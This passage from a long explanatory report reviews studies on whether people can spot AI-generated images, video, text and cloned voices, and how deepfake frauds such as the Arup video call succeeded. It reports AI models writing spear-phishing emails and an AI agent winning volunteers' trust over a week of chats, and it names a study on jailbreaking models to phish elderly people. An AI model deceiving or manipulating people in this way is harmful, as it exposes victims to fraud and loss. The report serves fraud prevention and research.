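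Postiglione and colleagues' participants did better than any of these groups. Assuming no bias towards either answer, their accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 1.3 on the YouTube footage and 1.6 on the home recordings. The face swaps changed one small region of a real video, and viewers knew which region to watch. On the YouTube footage, accuracy rose from about 67% when the face was small to 87% when it filled more of the picture. A fully generated street scene has no such region to concentrate on and no border between real and altered material.

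A border alone doesn't make a fake easy to spot, because people often missed inpainted images and outpainted videos, which also have one. Tool quality also matters. Postiglione and colleagues used face-swapping software that any amateur could download, while Liang and colleagues included some of the best commercial video generators.

Knowing the person on screen has less effect than one might expect. Viewers of the home recordings caught most of the swaps even though they were watching strangers. Familiarity may have helped viewers of the political speeches, but it probably made detection harder for Arisoy and colleagues' participants, because the manipulated clips showed the right face. In footage of a flood or an explosion there is often nobody to recognize, so viewers can only judge whether the scene looks natural or check whether the event happened.

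Longer clips give a forger more chances to make a mistake. In a study by Soprano and colleagues, workers missed far more manipulations in the collection where the typical clip lasted 7 seconds than in the one where it lasted 56 seconds. The collections also used different forgery methods, so length may explain only part of the gap.

Poor image quality has had mixed effects on people's ability to spot fakes. Blur made viewers in Josephs and colleagues' study worse at spotting face swaps, while people in Postiglione and colleagues' test did slightly better on the rougher home recordings. The two studies used different viewers and different fakes, and the flaws in the crude swaps may have been obvious enough to remain visible in shaky phone footage. The home recordings do show that footage can defeat automated detectors and still contain plenty of flaws that a person can notice.

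### Confidence and feedback

People who know that they can't judge a picture can ask for help, so overconfidence may do as much harm as being bad at spotting fakes. Whether people appear overconfident depends on how researchers ask. Xue and colleagues' participants predicted before the test that they would get 61.9% of the clips right, and they got 62.5%. But when they ranked themselves among 100 American adults, they placed themselves 12.8 places too high on average. They seem to have known that the task was hard but assumed that other people would find it harder.

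The averages conceal large overestimates and underestimates. The worst quarter of participants expected to be right 59% of the time but were right 45% of the time, while the best quarter expected 64% and achieved 82%. Xue and colleagues compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the least skilled people overrate themselves most. Some of the pattern is due to luck. Each person judged only 18 clips, and if all the clips were equally difficult, chance alone would give scores a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, compared with the actual 14. Many people in the bottom quarter therefore scored poorly because of bad luck they couldn't have predicted, as well as a lack of skill.

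People's confidence about a single item is more informative than their general view of their ability. In Tan and colleagues' study, people rated their confidence from 1 (a pure guess) to 7 (certainty), and accuracy rose from about 30% at a rating of 2 to 82% at a rating of 7. They were still overconfident overall, since their average rating corresponded to being right about 85% of the time and they were right 65% of the time. Postiglione and colleagues also found that people were surer of their correct answers than of their wrong ones, but that what they said beforehand about their ability didn't predict their accuracy. A company therefore learns nothing useful when an employee claims to be good at spotting fakes, but an employee's doubt about a particular item is worth acting on.

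Overconfidence may also help fakes spread. Xue and colleagues found that people who were too sure of their judgments were more willing to share videos they believed to be real. People who rated their own AI literacy highly were somewhat better at judging the videos, but they were also more overconfident.

Feedback helps people detect fake videos a little. Hashmi and colleagues had 110 people judge 40 clips from FakeAVCeleb, told them the right answer after each one, and then showed them the same clips again in a new order. They repeated this with clips from the Deepfake Detection Challenge. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0% on the first set and from 59.5% to 68.2% on the second. People missed fewer fakes, while their false-alarm rate barely changed. Their d′, a measure of how well they told fake clips from real ones, rose from about 0.72 to 0.95 on the first set and from about 0.51 to 0.96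 on the second. They had become better at judging these clips, whereas Levine's forewarned participants had only become more suspicious.

Participants had also already been told the answers, so getting almost a third of the clips wrong the second time is a poor result. About one in five initially correct judgments became wrong. The experiment doesn't show that anyone learned to recognize new fakes. Participants started the second set at 59.5%, below their starting score on the first, although the second set may have been harder. By the end, they rated their confidence 12 to 13 points above their accuracy.

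### Doubt about real pictures

The three images that fooled the most players in Roca and colleagues' game were all real photographs. Players were right only 12.6% of the time about the hardest one, which shows American troops in Afghanistan. Its light is unusual, and a fast shutter makes the helicopter's rotor blades look still. *Synthetic Realities* reported a similar result for video, with viewers recognizing only about 48% of the real nature footage as real. People have learned that AI images tend to look beautiful and slightly unnatural, but some real photographs also look that way.

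In *Synthetic Realities*, viewers called 57% of the fake clips and 36% of the real ones AI-generated. These rates give a response criterion (c) of about 0.09, a very slight leaning towards "real", so they don't support the paper's conclusion that viewers were biased towards assuming clips were synthetic. People can wrongly reject a third of genuine footage without being especially suspicious, because they are bad at telling real clips from fake ones.

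If fakes were rare and an insurer's staff judged evidence photographs only as accurately as Tan and colleagues' participants did, nearly all the photographs they flagged would come from honest customers. Anyone who wants to deny a real recording can exploit the same confusion, although Schiff and colleagues found that politicians have more trouble dismissing a scandal when the evidence is on video.

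In *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, Elmas (2026) studied detection outside the laboratory, in a Reddit community where members discuss whether pictures and videos are real. In 285 posts where the submitter knew the answer and later revealed it, the community's verdict was right 72.3% of the time. It missed 24 of 119 AI-generated items and wrongly rejected 55 of 166 real ones. That 33% false-alarm rate may be higher than for ordinary pictures, since people who want to test the community will choose real photographs that look fake.

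Over the year, the odds that the community would reject a real item as AI-generated rose by about 16% a month, while its accuracy on AI-generated items seems to have improved at a similar pace. Overall accuracy didn't change significantly. The members had apparently become more likely to answer "AI" without getting better at telling the difference.

About 70% of the comments that gave reasons relied on how an item looked or sounded, such as its lighting or a person's hands. Only 4% tried to trace the item to its source, although such evidence appeared about four times as often in the summaries of the community's reasoning. Tracing the source also works for the pictures that people judge least reliably by eye. The photograph of the troops in Afghanistan came from the United States National Archives, which viewers could not establish by examining the rotor blades.

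## Written messages and chat

A listener can compare a cloned voice with their memory of the real one, but an email has no voice or face. An employee who receives an email in a manager's name can check only the writing style, the content and the sender's address. These are all weak evidence of identity, because a fraudster can imitate a style, learn about a workplace from public web pages, and either register an address that resembles the real one or break into the real account.

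Most experiments on text have therefore tested the naturalness judgment. For an email, that judgment has little to do with fraud, because honest people also write with AI. It matters more in a chat with a stranger, where the lie may be that the stranger is a person.

### Judging prose by its style

The best-known experiments are dated because they used language models from before ChatGPT. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022), 4,600 people judged whether a person or an AI model had written self-descriptions like those in job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb listings. Accuracy in the three main experiments was between 50% and 52%. Paying people for right answers didn't improve accuracy, and neither did telling them the answer each time.

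The readers still agreed with one another more than they would have by chance, which means they shared some rules, and most of the rules were bad. The percentages below are changes in odds.

| Feature of the text | Readers' tendency to call it AI | Actual chance that it was AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 10.5% higher | 23% higher |
| Repetition | 8% higher | 47% higher |
| Grammatical mistakes | 5% higher | 15% lower |
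| First-person wording or family topics | lower | no significant difference |

Readers gave too little weight to useful clues about whether AI wrote a text. Jakesch and colleagues asked a separate group only to mark texts that were nonsensical or repetitive, and a simple rule based on those marks identified the source 58.8% of the time. People could therefore see some of the flaws, but readers asked directly whether AI wrote the texts were less accurate than the rule.

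A forger can exploit the faulty rules readers use to recognize human writing. When researchers selected AI-written descriptions with the features that readers associate with people, readers judged 65.7% of them to be human-written, compared with 51.7% of the descriptions that people had written. These rates give a d′ of about −0.36, close to the figure for the StyleGAN2 faces that looked more real than photographs.

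Most readers seem no better at spotting text from newer models. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), readers rated AI-written and human-written news almost equally likely to be machine-written. News from small models that anyone can download was as hard to identify as news from OpenAI's GPT-4o. After about 30 items, accuracy fell and readers increasingly answered "fake", apparently from fatigue.

People who write with AI every day may be a large exception. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to judge whether articles were AI-written or came from magazines and newspapers. The AI articles had the same headlines as the published ones. In the first set, which used GPT-4o, four people who rarely or never wrote with AI identified 56.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human-written ones, a d′ of roughly 0.1.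 Five frequent users identified 92.7% and wrongly flagged 3.3%, a d′ of about 3.3, which is far higher than that of any other unaided group discussed so far. Over 300 articles, including some from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, the majority vote of the five frequent users was wrong once.

Five people are too few to show how well frequent users do in general, and they were not equally reliable. One caught only 16.7% of the o1-pro articles, and none of those that the model had rewritten to sound more human, because this reader took informal writing as a sign of a human author. But the difference between the two groups is too large to dismiss. The frequent users knew which words chatbots overuse, while the others suspected any fancy word or neutral tone. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) also suggests that experience helps. In its experiment, 254 Czech speakers judged pairs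 of texts, and those who learned the answer after each pair became more accurate and better at knowing when they were unsure.

Feedback helped the Czech readers but not those in the 2022 experiments, possibly because today's chatbots have a recognizable house style, whereas Jakesch and colleagues had trained their models to produce the kind of text they were imitating. If so, the skill of spotting generated text depends on forgers leaving the house style in place. It also requires enough text to judge. Russell and colleagues used articles of up to 1,000 words, while a request for payment may be only three sentences long.

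### Live conversation

A chat lets the reader ask questions, which ought to help them recognize an AI. The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen tested this in 2025 with the form of the Turing test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges messages with a person and an AI system at the same time and must decide which is the person. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes the experiments. The researchers randomly assigned 126 students and 158 online participants to be judges or human conversation partners, and gave the judges five minutes. A later repeat had 205 new participants and gave judges 15 minutes.

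In some rounds the researchers gave the AI model a persona, telling it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. The table shows how often judges picked the AI model as the human. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Model and length of chat | With a persona | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, 5 minutes | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, 5 minutes | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-5, 15 minutes | 59% | not reported |
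| LLaMa-3.1-405B, 15 minutes | 56% | not reported |

Judges chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, as the human in 23% of the short chats and 17% of the long ones, so they were making some effort to tell the person from the program.

When a judge compares two partners side by side, d′ is √2 × z(share of correct answers). Judges correctly identified GPT-4.5 27% of the time when it used the persona (d′ ≈ −0.87) and 64% of the time when it didn't (d′ ≈ 0.51). The negative d′ means that judges still noticed a difference between the model and the person, but took the model for the human. They tended to treat typos, gaps in knowledge and casual replies as signs of a human, which a model can produce on request.

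The longer chats don't seem to have helped the judges, since LLaMa's figure stayed at 56%. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.5, but it faced different judges under different conditions. Shared background may help judges more than extra time. The students did slightly better than the online participants, and UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* suggests that they could ask each other about campus life. Colleagues could ask each other about their workplace in the same way, but this would be less useful against a fraudster who had read the company's website.

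Bergen concluded that the models could act human but were less able to work out what that required. A newer test casts doubt on the second conclusion. In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen ran a Turing test in Finnish in which ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own instructions for passing as a person (*Cultural Competence in Context*, 2026). They expected it to fail, because models learn from far less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 mistook the model for the human and three were unsure.

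With so few judges, the true success rate among those who decided could be anywhere from about 35% to 67%, so the result doesn't prove that Finns can't tell AI from humans. Half of the judges began by assessing the language, but when they relied on it they were wrong more often than right, typically because they took colloquial Finnish as proof of a human. They did better when they asked about personal experience or probed for known weaknesses of AI models.

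### Phishing emails

All these people knew that an AI might have written what they were reading. Phishing trials are closer to ordinary life, and they measure whether people act on a message. A phishing email tries to get its recipient to click a link or give something away, and spear phishing tailors the email to one person. In a trial, the link leads to a harmless page that records the click.

In an early trial with GPT-4, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), emails designed by human experts drew far more clicks than the model's. A year later the gap seemed to have closed. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people around universities who agreed to receive targeted marketing emails and learned only afterwards that the emails were phishing and that the researchers had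 counted clicks. Each person received either an ordinary scam email as a control, an email written by human experts, one that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote from public information about them, or one that the model wrote in the same way and a person then checked. The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same click rates.

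*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports a study of 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California, who had consented to a study of behavior around emails. Each received one to three AI-written emails, and clicking led straight to an explanation. The study included no control message and no human-written message.

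Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran the largest and most recent trial, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They sent emails to 7,741 staff of a German university as part of its compulsory security training. The university warned staff that a phishing exercise was coming, but they did not individually consent and could not opt out.

| Share who clicked | Generic or control email | Human experts, targeted | AI, targeted | AI with human help |
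|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, 2023 | 19–28% | 69–79% | 30–44% | 43–81% |
| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | 12% | 54% | 54% | 56% |
| Heiding and Lermen, 2025 | not tested | not tested | 11% | not tested |
| Czybik and colleagues, 2026 | 4.1% (human), 3.7% (AI) | 24.2% | 10.0% | not tested |

The figures in each column are not directly comparable, because the 2024 participants had signed up for emails from strangers, the German staff had just had a warning, and the emails offered different things. The 11% figure doesn't show that older people are safer than students. It is the share of volunteers who clicked (12 people), and the rate per email was only about 4.5%. Heiding and Lermen think their volunteers were more cautious than usual, because they knew about the study and got several emails within days. One who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, had recently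 almost lost money in a real scam, but the bank declined the transaction.

Comparisons within a trial are safer, but the 2024 tie between AI and human experts is weaker evidence of the AI's skill than it looks. With about 25 people in each group, the true rate behind a result of 54% could be roughly 35% to 72%. The experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, while the AI tool wrote a separate one for each person. In the German trial, a senior researcher spent seven minutes on each of 100 people, using the same kind of public information as the AI models, and got more than twice as many clicks as they did. But Czybik and colleagues, who ran that trial, used small models that run on a single graphics card and are well behind the best commercial ones, and they describe their result as a lower bound.

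They also report that AI personalization almost tripled the click rate, which is probably an overestimate. They could personalize emails only for staff with public information online, but most staff who received generic emails had none. In a smaller control group who did have such information, roughly 6% clicked on generic emails, so personalization came closer to doubling the rate.

Fluent writing by itself added nothing measurable. The generic email by GPT-4o drew 3.7% and the human-written one 4.1%, though they had different subjects, a survey and a password reset, so the comparison doesn't isolate style. Whether the message fits the recipient's life seems to matter more. In *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), 180 American workers rated phishing emails that GPT-4o had written with increasing amounts of detail about their jobs. Each of the three steps up in detail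 added only 2.4 points out of 100 to how convincing the emails seemed, but raised by 28% the odds that people said they would click. Accurate details about a role or a project helped, while wrong or vague ones made people suspicious. Participants knew that every email was fake and only stated what they would do.

More information about the target doesn't always help the attacker. In the German trial, about 12% of staff with a little or a moderate amount of public information clicked on the personalized emails, but the rate was only around half that among staff with the most. Czybik and colleagues found that the models paraphrased and drifted when given more material, so the emails included fewer concrete details.

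Readers also judge an email by its sender, which was the most common reason for suspicion among participants in Heiding and colleagues' 2024 study. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), readers found AI-written emails less suspicious the more personal they were and the more credible the sender seemed. The sender is the only identity cue an email has, and an attacker who has taken over a colleague's account can supply it.

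Software may catch phishing emails that readers miss, but results vary widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97.25% of the phishing emails in Heiding and colleagues' collection and none of the 18 legitimate ones, though that sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 15%. The German university's commercial filter flagged one of 3,949 emails. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute where two of the team work, advises organizations to include personalized attacks in their training and to assume that some accounts will still be compromised.

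### Relationships built on text

Some frauds don't require impersonating anyone the victim knows. In a romance-baiting scam, an invented friend or admirer chats with the victim for weeks and then recommends a fraudulent investment. Because the person is invented, the scammer has no real voice to match and the victim has no real address to check.

For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked in scam operations, many of them forced into the job by traffickers. In one division of about 300 people, 87% did the early work of finding targets and winning their trust, nearly all of it by text. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT daily, mainly to polish, translate and draft replies. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Senior staff still handled the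 final stage, when the victim pays.

To test whether AI could do the trust-building, the team had 22 volunteers chat over WhatsApp for a week with two partners. The volunteers believed both were people, but one was an AI agent running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI agent persuaded 46% of volunteers, compared with 18% for the human partners. Volunteers also reported more trust in the AI agent and sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages, and several praised it as a good listener.

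In a group of 22, that is a difference of about six people. The two partners recommended different apps, which may account for some of the difference, and the human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not practiced criminals. The result is still worrying, because even an AI agent that only matched a professional could hold thousands of such conversations at once. Unlike the judges in a Turing test, the volunteers had no reason to ask whether they were talking to a machine. Some had moments of doubt, usually when their partner seemed to know too much.

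### Cheap messages or familiar voices

People who consider text the most dangerous medium point mainly to its low cost. Heiding and Lermen argue that AI changes the economics of fraud, because one attacker can write endless variants in any language and keep up long conversations with many victims. In the German trial, the AI-written emails cost about $0.03 each, or roughly 30 cents per click. The human-written ones took the researcher about 29 minutes per click, which is nearly $5 even at $10 an hour. An attacker therefore has little reason to care that nine in ten of the AI-written emails fail.

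Using AI for long scam conversations is less economical, at least for now. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that forced labor was still cheaper than paying for AI models. But the price of running a model keeps falling, and automated scams don't need a building full of workers that police could raid.

The opposing view is that people already distrust messages from strangers, so better prose helps a fraudster less than a familiar voice would. Fraudsters could always write a plausible letter, but few could convincingly imitate a target's relative. Generic emails written by people and by AI had nearly identical results, which supports this view. Experiments on voice clones also support it, because listeners accepted a clone as the same speaker much more often than they accepted a different person. Even the smaller gap between those two rates, in Tang and Groh's test, was far larger than any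 improvement that fluency has made to an email's results.

But a low click rate is poor evidence of distrust, because many of the German staff who didn't click may have been on holiday or never opened the email. The argument also covers only unsolicited messages. By day seven of the week-long WhatsApp chats, participants were no longer talking to a stranger. An email from a colleague's hijacked account isn't unsolicited in the usual sense either, and Czybik and colleagues cite a trial at another university in which AI-written emails of this kind worked as well as human-written ones.

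The second view, that AI adds more to a phone call than to an email, seems right for a single urgent request in the name of someone the victim knows. The first view is more convincing for mass campaigns and invented companions, where volume and patience matter more than proof of identity. How much more AI adds to a call is unknown, because none of these trials sent the same request to comparable people, some by email and others by a call in a cloned voice. A click on a link is also weak evidence that someone would make a bank transfer.

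Criminals can combine text and video. The operations that Gressel and colleagues studied run almost entirely on text, but when a victim wants proof that the admirer exists, staff routinely arrange a short face-swapped video call and then return to text.

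## The Arup video call and other impersonation frauds

The fraudsters who took HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) from Arup, a London-based engineering firm, also moved from text to video and back. The case is unusually informative because police and the company have described how an employee in the Hong Kong office reacted during the fraud.

### From a suspicious message to 15 transfers

In mid-January 2024, a finance employee at the office received a message in the name of the company's chief financial officer in the United Kingdom. It said a secret transaction had to go ahead, according to Kong's report on the police briefing, *Everyone looked real*. The employee correctly suspected phishing, SC Media reports.

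The employee joined the video meeting that followed despite his suspicions. *Deep sham* (Chen and Hu, 2024) reports that these faded when he saw people who looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. All of them were fake. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the supposed executive spent most of the meeting giving investment instructions and ended it in a hurry. The fraudsters also used WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls to seem credible. Within a week the employee had made 15 transfers to five local accounts.

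Fortune (2024) reported that he discovered the fraud when he checked with the head office. Police received a report on January 29, after the money had gone, and announced the case in early February without naming the company. In May, Arup confirmed to Fortune that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images. Its chief information officer, Rob Greig, later called the crime "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025), because nobody had broken into the company's systems.

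Accounts differ on how many real employees attended the meeting. Kong says there was only one. The Standard reports that the fraudsters told other staff to attend too, and *Beware of Artificial Intelligence Scam* (2024), a notice from Macau's Judiciary Police, also mentions several employees. If several attended, each may have taken the others' silence as a sign that nothing was wrong.

### A recording, not a conversation

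The Arup meeting was almost certainly a recording. Police superintendent Baron Chan said in February 2024 that the fraudsters had prepared the videos in advance and had no dialogue with the victim (HKFP, 2024). *LCQ9*, the Hong Kong government's written reply to a legislator that June, repeats this. Police believed the fraudsters had built the meeting from public footage and audio of the executive. The fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining payment instructions by instant message.

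Neither statement explains how police knew, and the investigation was still open in June. But the two statements are consistent, and the hurried ending makes sense if the "executive" could not answer questions. It is less clear whether the one-to-one video calls were also recordings.

A recording lets a forger discard bad versions and avoid improvising, but it can't respond. The employee could probably have exposed it by asking the fake chief financial officer almost any question. Tyler Chan, a senior inspector, told The Standard that fraudsters pose as supervisors because subordinates tend not to interrupt them, and leave quickly so that nobody asks for clarification. The trick worked again in May 2024 at a multinational trading company, where a staff member watched nearly half an hour of video and then lost nearly HK$4 million. Police believe the video was altered public footage.

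Experiments with short clips are therefore more relevant to Arup than to a live conversation. In a live call, the target can test the caller, but the caller can also hear the target's doubts and dispel them.

### How video removed the doubt

The written message made the employee rightly suspicious, but the video call persuaded him to drop his suspicion. Irakli Beridze, a United Nations official, had predicted this in The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO’s Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019), saying that a familiar voice and familiar expressions on a video call would leave a victim with no doubts. The faces on the Arup call matched the people being impersonated, which also made the fakes in Arisoy and colleagues' experiment hard to reject.

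The employee then acted on instant messages, which offered no better proof of identity than the message he had distrusted. The meeting mainly made these later messages believable. Many of the instructions came by text, so it would be misleading to call this simply a video fraud.

How much should a convincing video have reassured him? Groh and colleagues' 2023 experiment allows a rough estimate. Viewers who were looking for fakes accepted 28% of the fabricated videos with synthetic voices and 86% of the genuine ones. The odds of fraud after watching a video that seems genuine are then:

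odds afterwards = odds before × (0.28 ÷ 0.86) ≈ odds before × 0.33

If the employee had thought fraud and an honest request equally likely, a convincing video should have lowered the chance of fraud only from 50% to about 25%, which is still far too high for a transfer of this size. This estimate is only illustrative because it uses figures from clips of presidents, not a company meeting. The employee might have been a better judge if they knew the executive well, but would probably have been a worse one if they weren't thinking about deepfakes.

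The colleagues may have made matters worse. Whoever had faked one face had faked them all, so four convincing faces were much weaker evidence than four separate confirmations. Someone who counted them as separate would multiply the odds of fraud by 0.33 four times and put the chance of fraud at about 1%, which is far too low.

### Five other cases

Other fraudsters have relied mainly on the phone, and some have posed as politicians or relatives.

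| Case | Medium | Supposed identity | Pressure on the target | Loss | What exposed the fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British energy firm, 2019 | Phone, then email | Head of the parent company, whom the victim knew | Pay within an hour | €220,000 | A call to the real executive, after the first payment |
| Arup, 2024 | Text and recorded video | Chief financial officer and colleagues | Secret deal, hurried meeting | HK$200 million | A check with head office, after 15 transfers |
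| Ferrari, 2024 | WhatsApp, then a live phone call | Chief executive, whom the target knew | Secret and urgent deal | None | A personal question |
| Italian business leaders, 2025 | Phone | Defense minister and his staff | Ransom for hostages | Almost €1 million, later frozen | Calls to the real minister, one of them after payment |
| Sharon Brightwell, 2025 | Phone | Daughter | Car accident, bail money | $15,000 | A call with the real daughter, after payment |
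| US and British companies, 2024–26 | Calls with imitated voices or images | Chief executives and outside lawyers | Confidential deal | About $129 million | Not reported |

The last row describes allegations. On November 5, 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men, whom police had arrested in Spain and the United Kingdom between June and September. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) summarizes the charges, which include wire fraud, identity theft and money laundering. According to Heaton's *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (2026), extradition requests were still pending in late November, and one defendant's lawyers deny the charges. The reported victims include a Missouri hospital system that lost nearly $5 million, a Florida pet food company that lost $5.2 million, and a British technology company that lost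 about $11.5 million.

In all five frauds that succeeded, the impersonation was only part of the deception. At the energy firm, the caller gave the order by phone and sent the bank details by email, according to *An AI first*, a Washington Post report carried by the Daily Herald. In Italy, the fraudsters made the appeal in the cloned voice of the minister, Guido Crosetto, and a fictitious "General Giovanni Montalbano" supplied the account, according to D'Alessandro (2025) in *Scammers clone Italian defence minister's voice with AI in ransom scheme*. Brightwell heard a young woman sobbing about an accident, and then a man told her to withdraw cash and put it in a box, which a driver collected, according to The Nightly's *Sharon Brightwell*. In the 2026 case, the supposed chief executive said a lawyer would be in touch, and the lawyer gave the bank details, according to Heaton.

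Listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study were better at spotting voice clones in longer clips, but a scammer imitating a crying daughter needs only a few sentences of cloned speech before someone else takes the phone. A generator that couldn't sustain ten minutes of natural conversation might still be good enough for such a call.

### Why people act

The energy firm's managing director thought his boss's request was "rather strange", as he later wrote in an email to the insurer, but he paid because the caller sounded so much like his boss that he didn't feel able to refuse. He had spoken to his boss several times before, and he recognized the slight German accent and the melody of the voice. Like the Arup employee, he doubted the message at first but set his doubt aside because he was confident he knew who was speaking. Rank probably helped the fraud too, since a subordinate who thinks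 a request is odd may assume that the boss knows something he doesn't.

The payment was due within an hour, on a Friday afternoon, supposedly to avoid late fees. Saurabh Shintre, a researcher at the security company Symantec, told the Post that stress stops victims from asking why the chief executive is calling them. He added that some fake voices wouldn't fool a calm listener, and that fraudsters explain away the glitches by claiming to be in a car or an elevator.

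An emergency can create urgency without an order from a boss. Brightwell believed her daughter was in trouble. Scammers asked the Italian business leaders to help their country ransom kidnapped journalists, a few weeks after Italy secured the release of a real journalist, Cecilia Sala, from prison in Tehran. Massimo Moratti, the former owner of the football club Inter Milan, made two payments totaling almost €1 million, believing the Bank of Italy would reimburse him, sources told StratNews Global.

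The victims differed in how well they knew the voice being imitated. Brightwell had known her daughter's voice for a lifetime. The man who paid the supposed general was, by Crosetto's own account, a stranger to him, and may have known the minister's voice only from public appearances. A fraudster posing as a public figure has plenty of recordings to copy, and the target has few private memories to compare the imitation with.

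Secrecy is especially useful to a fraudster because it makes ordinary caution look like misconduct. The Arup employee was handling a "secret transaction". The Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages that asked for "utmost discretion" about a big acquisition and promised a non-disclosure agreement, according to *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024). In both cases, asking a colleague whether the deal was real would have seemed to breach confidentiality. Confidentiality also gave the Ferrari caller an excuse for using an unfamiliar number.

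Success can make fraudsters greedy and sometimes careless. The energy firm's caller asked for a second payment later the same day, after claiming that the parent company had sent a reimbursement. The managing director became suspicious because no reimbursement had arrived and the new call came from an Austrian number. The Italian news agency ANSA (2025) reports that Moratti also allegedly received a request for another million euros. Brightwell's callers demanded a further $30,000, according to FOX 13's *Dover woman loses $15K after scammers used artificial intelligence to impersonate daughter*. Both the director and Brightwell's family used the second demand as another chance to check.

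### Checks that worked, and checks the fraudsters supplied

A call-back check works only if the fraudster doesn't control it. After the second request, the managing director phoned his boss directly. While he was talking to the real Johannes, the fake one rang and demanded to speak to him. Brightwell's grandson put her on the phone with her real daughter. One Italian businessman, a friend of Crosetto's, asked the minister why his secretary had called for his mobile number, and Crosetto's staff confirmed that nobody had.

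The fraudsters offered their own way to verify a call. According to the security manager of EssilorLuxottica, an eyewear company, a supposed member of the minister's staff wanted its top management to call back urgently on a Belgian number, because the minister was at a NATO meeting (la Repubblica, *Fake Crosetto scam, the hunt for money*, 2025). The company wasn't taken in, but a less careful one could have rung the number, heard the "minister" and believed that it had verified the call.

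The caller's number is no more reliable. Some of the Italian calls appeared to come from the ministry, and Brightwell's call seemed to come from her daughter's phone, according to WFLA's *Hillsborough woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter’s voice* (2025). An unfamiliar number was a useful warning at Ferrari and the energy firm only because those fraudsters hadn't disguised theirs. Hanging up and dialing the known number is still worthwhile, because faking a number doesn't redirect calls made to it.

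In the 2026 case, the lawyer may have seemed to independently confirm what the chief executive had said. Heaton, whose consultancy advises companies on technology, argues that the second voice was there to stop anyone from checking. This interpretation fits the scheme, and the colleagues in the Arup meeting could have had the same effect.

A video call may not expose an impostor, even when the suspicious party requests it. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that managers at the American subsidiary of a telecommunications company kept a departed employee on the payroll for years and collected his salary. The managers allegedly recruited an impostor when the parent company's human resources staff wanted an exit interview, and the impostor used an AI program to look like the employee when the staff asked for video. Greig made a live deepfake of himself in about 45 minutes, though he found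 it unconvincing. In 2024, Hong Kong police advised people to watch for distortions after asking a caller to turn their head. This would have exposed a recording, but it is a weaker test of software that alters a face live.

Knowledge of a shared experience is harder to fake. The Ferrari executive asked which book the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. The question worked because the answer was recent and private. A new employee might have no such memory, and a junior one might not dare to say "Sorry, Benedetto, but I need to identify you." A company can help by requiring a call-back for every large or unusual payment, whoever asks, so that employees can follow a rule and don't have to accuse the boss of being an impostor.

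### Would sharper eyes and ears have saved them?

If the Arup employee had noticed that the faces were artificial, he presumably wouldn't have sent the money. But he would have had to notice this while listening to instructions from someone he took for a senior executive. In Groh and colleagues' research, unprompted viewers usually voiced no suspicion of fabricated videos, even though no boss was giving them orders.

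The Ferrari case is the best evidence that noticing flaws in a fake helps people catch it. People familiar with the episode told Bloomberg that the imitation of Vigna's southern Italian accent was spot-on, but that the executive picked up slight mechanical intonations. He was already suspicious of the request, and the messages had come from an unfamiliar number with an unfamiliar profile picture. What he heard gave him another reason to ask the question that exposed the fraud.

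People discovered the other frauds mostly without listening or looking for flaws. The managing director noticed a missing reimbursement and a foreign number. Crosetto's friend became curious about a call from a secretary, and the approach to EssilorLuxottica also began with a supposed assistant, so neither had to judge a minister's cloned voice. Brightwell insisted afterwards that nothing could have convinced her the voice wasn't her daughter's. Arup's employee, the managing director and Brightwell all learned the truth by contacting someone they could have contacted before they paid.

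Better perception would still help if it made people check more often. Going by Groh and colleagues' 2023 figures, the impression that something is fake raises the odds of fraud about fivefold, which is enough to justify a phone call but not an accusation against the chief financial officer. Calling the real executive gives a much clearer answer and doesn't become less reliable as generators improve.

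These cases can't show how often people avoid fraud by noticing a fake. Someone who hangs up on a robotic imitation of their daughter's voice has no loss to report and probably won't make the local news. Many attempts may fail this way, and nearly all of them would go unrecorded.

### Which cases become public, and whether they involved AI

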